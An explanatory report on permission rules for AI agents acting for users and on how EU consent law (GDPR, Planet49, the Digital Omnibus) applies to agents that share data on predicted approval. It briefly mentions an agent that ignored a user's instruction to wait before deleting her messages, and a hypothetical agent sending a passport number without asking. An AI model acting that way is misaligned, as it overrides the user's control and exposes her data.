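| Spending | A $35 ride to the airport | $12 travel insurance, a $25 lounge pass | Pay only the ride company |
| Sending or publishing | Messages to the dinner host, a roommate and a colleague | A call to the airport, a public post about the trip | Contact only people in the address book, and never post publicly |
| Deleting | Moving a promotional email to the bin, deleting a duplicate itinerary | Permanently deleting an old work timesheet | Move things to the bin, but never delete them permanently |
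| Private information | None | Reading bank transactions and private messages | Never |

A spending limit would fail here because a $40 limit allows all three purchases, while a $30 limit blocks the ride and allows the two extras. "Buy only what I asked for" expresses the user's wish much better, but ordinary code cannot apply it. She or a reviewing model would have to judge what she asked for. An enforceable rule needs to refer to something the code can observe, such as the payee, the recipient or the folder.

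Users may find it easier to write a rule when the first real case comes up, as Conleash allows, than in advance. Conleash's users made lasting approvals in nearly half their decisions, while fewer than a fifth of the rules in Yan's study settled anything. The studies are too different to compare directly, but they suggest that people will commit to a rule in advance if it is narrow and concrete.

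Yan suggests that a system could propose a narrower rule based on patterns in a user's answers, which she would then confirm. For example, after she has approved several messages to the same person, it might offer to allow all messages to them. Her decisions would last longer, but careless approvals would also lead to proposals, and she might confirm those just as carelessly. Yan also proposes that the settings screen show how often the "ask" setting is likely to interrupt the user. For actions she can undo, a short countdown could give her time to cancel without requiring an answer.

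### When a fixed rule meets a new case

Janus is a system that turns a single decision into a broader rule. Yan cites tests of Janus with simulated users, in which a rule that was right for one case did not always fit a later one.

Li and colleagues give the example of a rule that lets an agent email only addresses at the user's own company. The rule would block an urgent reply to a client but let the agent send one employee's medical note to the entire staff. In terms of contextual integrity, it restricts the recipient but leaves out the type of information and the conditions under which it may be shared. Adding those would stop the agent from sending the medical note, but the rule would take longer to write and would still not cover every situation.

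The user can make an exception for the blocked reply, but she may never learn about the medical note, so her "allow" rules should be narrower than her "never" rules. Conleash doesn't let her override a "never" rule, which protects her from approving something in a hurry but means she must change the rule itself whenever it is wrong.

For Yue's inbox, an enforced rule that let the agent move messages to the bin but never empty it would have worked better than "never delete" or "ask before each deletion". She could have restored the messages even if the agent had ignored her instruction to wait. A "never delete" rule would have prevented the agent from clearing anything, even after she had approved its suggestions, and asking before each deletion could have produced hundreds of prompts.

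## Consent law and software that answers for a person

A rule that a user writes is her own decision, even if she later regrets it. When a learned policy shares her data because she would probably have agreed, it is less clear that she has decided anything. This matters in European law because companies often need a person's consent to handle their personal data.

### What counts as consent

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, which she gives through a statement or a clear affirmative action. The EDPB (2026), the board of Europe's data protection authorities, treats consent as invalid if any of these four conditions is missing. Article 7 of the GDPR, *Conditions for consent*, adds that the company must be able to prove that the person consented. She may withdraw her consent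 at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it.

In *Planet49* (2019), a case about an online lottery, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), explained what an indication of someone's wishes requires. The lottery's entry page had two tick boxes. The first was empty, and players had to tick it to enter, which let sponsors contact them with offers. The second was already ticked and allowed cookies, small files that recorded the player's behaviour on advertisers' websites. An appeal court in Frankfurt had accepted the second box because players would realise that they could untick it.

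The CJEU ruled that a box ticked in advance does not produce valid consent, because consent requires active behaviour. If someone leaves the tick in place, nobody can tell whether she agreed or didn't notice the box. The company running the lottery had argued that players consented by pressing the button to enter. The court replied that consent must relate to the particular use of data, so a company cannot infer it from wishes a person expressed for another purpose. The company also had to tell players how long the cookies would last and whether third parties could read them.

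The court did not decide whether the lottery could require players to accept advertising to enter, because the German court had not asked. Many players who left the box ticked may have been happy to have the cookies, but the company still lacked their consent.

### A passport number shared by prediction

Suppose in March a user approves sending her passport number to an airline. In June she asks her agent to look for a hotel. Its learned policy estimates a 95% chance that she would share the number with a booking site, so the agent sends it to the site without asking her. The site then claims she consented.

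The claim is weakest on specificity, because the policy infers agreement to one use of her data from agreement to another, which *Planet49* rules out. If she had gone back to the same airline for the same purpose, her first approval might still have covered the transfer, but then the agent would not have needed to predict anything. ARIEL, which reuses a past approval only when it logically implies the new one, is closer to that case than a system that looks for similar people.

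She was not informed either, because she did not know that the site would receive the number or how it would use it. The agent may have read the site's privacy notice, but no GDPR rule treats information that software has processed as known to its user.

Her agreement was also not unambiguous, because she made no statement and took no action. Wu and colleagues' assistant matched about 85% of the sharing decisions people made, but even one that matched all of them would only predict what a person would do, and a prediction can't replace her own statement or action.

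It is harder to say whether she agreed freely. Nobody pressured her, but she had no opportunity to refuse. The requirement that consent be free would matter more if the agent's maker made users switch on the learned policy. Under the GDPR, whether consent is free depends heavily on whether a company offers a service only to people who consent to data use the service does not need.

She also cannot withdraw an agreement she has never heard of. Deleting her approval from March may not help if the policy also learns from similar people. The booking site, in turn, may be unable to prove consent, because the message it received from her agent may look the same whether she tapped "Allow" or the policy guessed.

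*Planet49* concerned a pre-ticked box, so applying it to a learned policy is arguable but not settled law. The extension is small, though, because a tick that a company places for the user and a yes that a model supplies for her both stand in for an action she did not take.

### Sharing without consent

Consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data under the GDPR, and Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, explains in *Conditions for Valid Consent* that none ranks above the others. Another ground covers data that a company needs to perform a contract with a person, or to take steps she has requested before making one. An airline that needs a passport number for an international flight she asked to book can rely on this ground, whatever her agent predicted about her wishes. The hotel site can rely on it only if it needs the number for her booking, not if it wants the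 number for a marketing profile.

The legal test for such data is therefore whether the task requires it, which is close to what the data minimisers described earlier try to establish. A policy trained on her past answers instead predicts how she would answer. The legal test also gives her less control than she may want, because the contract ground does not require the airline to ask her each time.

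Contract has limits as a legal ground for processing personal data. If an agent buys a lounge pass that its user never requested, the seller cannot simply assume that she is party to a contract. Whether the purchase binds her depends on contract law. The GDPR also has stricter rules for health data, and needing the data for an ordinary contract does not satisfy them. A restaurant that stores a diner's allergies from an online booking would normally need her explicit consent, and a prediction that she would agree could hardly count as that.

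### What regulators have written about agents

Two data protection authorities published documents on AI agents in early 2026. In January, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2026) predicted that people's own agents could soon pay for goods, book flights and help with household finances. William Malcolm, one of its executive directors, said people needed assurance that their information was secure before trusting such systems. The ICO report sets out four scenarios for the next two to five years and, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy, states that it is not guidance.

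In February, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published more detailed guidance, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), for organisations that use agents to process personal data. According to the law firm Linklaters' summary, these organisations remain responsible for complying with the law and for judging whether the agent's effects on people are proportionate. The AEPD also warns of an "illusion of reliability", in which an agent looks consistent although nobody properly understands its behaviour. A learned policy that is usually right could easily create that illusion.

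On this view, a company is not excused because its agent chose to share the data. PPC Land (2026) notes that the Spanish document is not an enforcement ruling, and neither authority's publication binds a court.

### Signals a browser can send

Some software already answers privacy questions for people, using a choice they made in advance. With Global Privacy Control, the browser sends each website a request not to sell or share the user's personal data. Businesses covered by California's privacy law must honour it. In *California's Opt Me Out Act*, written for the state's privacy agency, Mahoney (2026) says that people would otherwise have to opt out one website at a time.

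Some browsers now offer an opt-out signal, while others need an extension. A California law signed in 2025 will require every browser to include the signal from 1 January 2027. According to Orrick's *California enacts browser opt-out signal legislation* (2025), the setting must be easy for "a reasonable person to locate and configure".

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Its Article 88b would have let browsers send a person's consent as well as their refusal.

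| | Global Privacy Control in California | Proposed Article 88b |
|---|---|---|
| What the signal can express | An opt-out from the sale or sharing of data | Consent, refusal, or an objection to direct marketing |
| Who must honour it | Businesses covered by the state's privacy law | Companies with online services, except media services |
| When browsers must offer it | By 1 January 2027 | Four years after the law takes effect, with smaller companies exempt |
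| Position in early December 2026 | Law | Proposal, which the member states have rejected |

The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the article and justifies the media exemption as a way to protect the income of independent journalism. Under the exemption, news sites could have kept showing cookie banners to people whose browsers had already refused consent.

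The EDPB and the EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, strongly supported the aim of reducing consent fatigue and mentioned these signals as an example (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). Germany and France opposed the plan, warning of harm to the European economy. On 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed on a position that omitted the plan. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the Council's text still requires consent for most cookies, exempts six purposes, and makes a site wait four months after a refusal before asking again.

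The proposal could still return, because the European Parliament has not adopted its own position and the two institutions must negotiate once it does. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament's position in February.

### Why a no is easier to automate

Under Article 88b, a browser could send consent only if that consent met all the GDPR's conditions, but the article set no such requirement for a refusal. Similarly, Article 21(5) of the GDPR already lets people use automated means to object to online services' use of their data. The GDPR has no matching provision for consent, and people can use California's signal only to refuse.

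One reason is that a refusal can be general. Someone who doesn't want any website to sell her data can refuse without knowing which websites she will visit or what each would do with it. Consent has to be specific and informed, so "yes to everything" is almost by definition invalid.

The legal starting point also matters. Where EU law requires consent, silence means no, so an automated refusal leaves the person where she would have been if she had done nothing. In California, a business may generally sell an adult's data until she opts out, so an automated refusal changes what the business may do. In both places, a mistaken refusal is easier to repair than a mistaken consent, as with Chrome's silenced prompts.

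All this concerns refusals that a person has chosen. A new problem would arise if software guessed that she would refuse and sent a binding refusal in her name. This would expose none of her data, but under the Council's text the site could not ask her again for four months. If the guess was wrong, she could miss a useful feature and might never learn that the software had refused it for her.

### Whether software could ever say yes

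The GDPR's introductory notes accept "choosing technical settings" as a way to consent, as long as the choice clearly shows that the person accepts the proposed use of her data. A traveller who sets her agent to give her passport number to one named airline, for bookings she has requested, has taken an action that she can later reverse. If she also knows what the airline will do with the number, she has a good claim to have consented, even if the agent sends it while she is asleep.

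BEUC (2026), a European consumer organisation, supports automated signals for agreement as well as refusal, because they would give people one central place to be informed and to choose. These signals would replace consent banners, and the Council acknowledges in its February text that people who keep meeting the same request may "consent just in order to avoid repeating requests". A setting that people choose once, when they aren't trying to reach a page, may express what they want better than their answers to repeated banners.

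The main objection is that convenient settings tend to be too broad to count as valid consent. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, accepts the aim of making refusals last longer but wants strict conditions on any signal, partly to prevent it from becoming another way to track people. Rijo (2026), in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix Google lobbied*, reports that a coalition of 19 organisations asked for Article 88b to be restored with signals that bind each company separately for each purpose. That would fit the requirement that consent be specific, but someone who uses 100 websites with three purposes each would have to make 300 choices.

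A learned policy could help with those choices by suggesting answers for her to confirm, but how it presented them would matter legally. Filling in 300 boxes and treating her silence as approval would repeat what the lottery company did. A button marked "Share these" is harder to judge. Pressing it is an action and, unlike pressing the lottery's entry button, concerns the sharing itself. But she may have read only the first few lines, and a court could doubt that she had made an informed choice about the rest. The safer design would fill in the refusals and leave her to select each yes.
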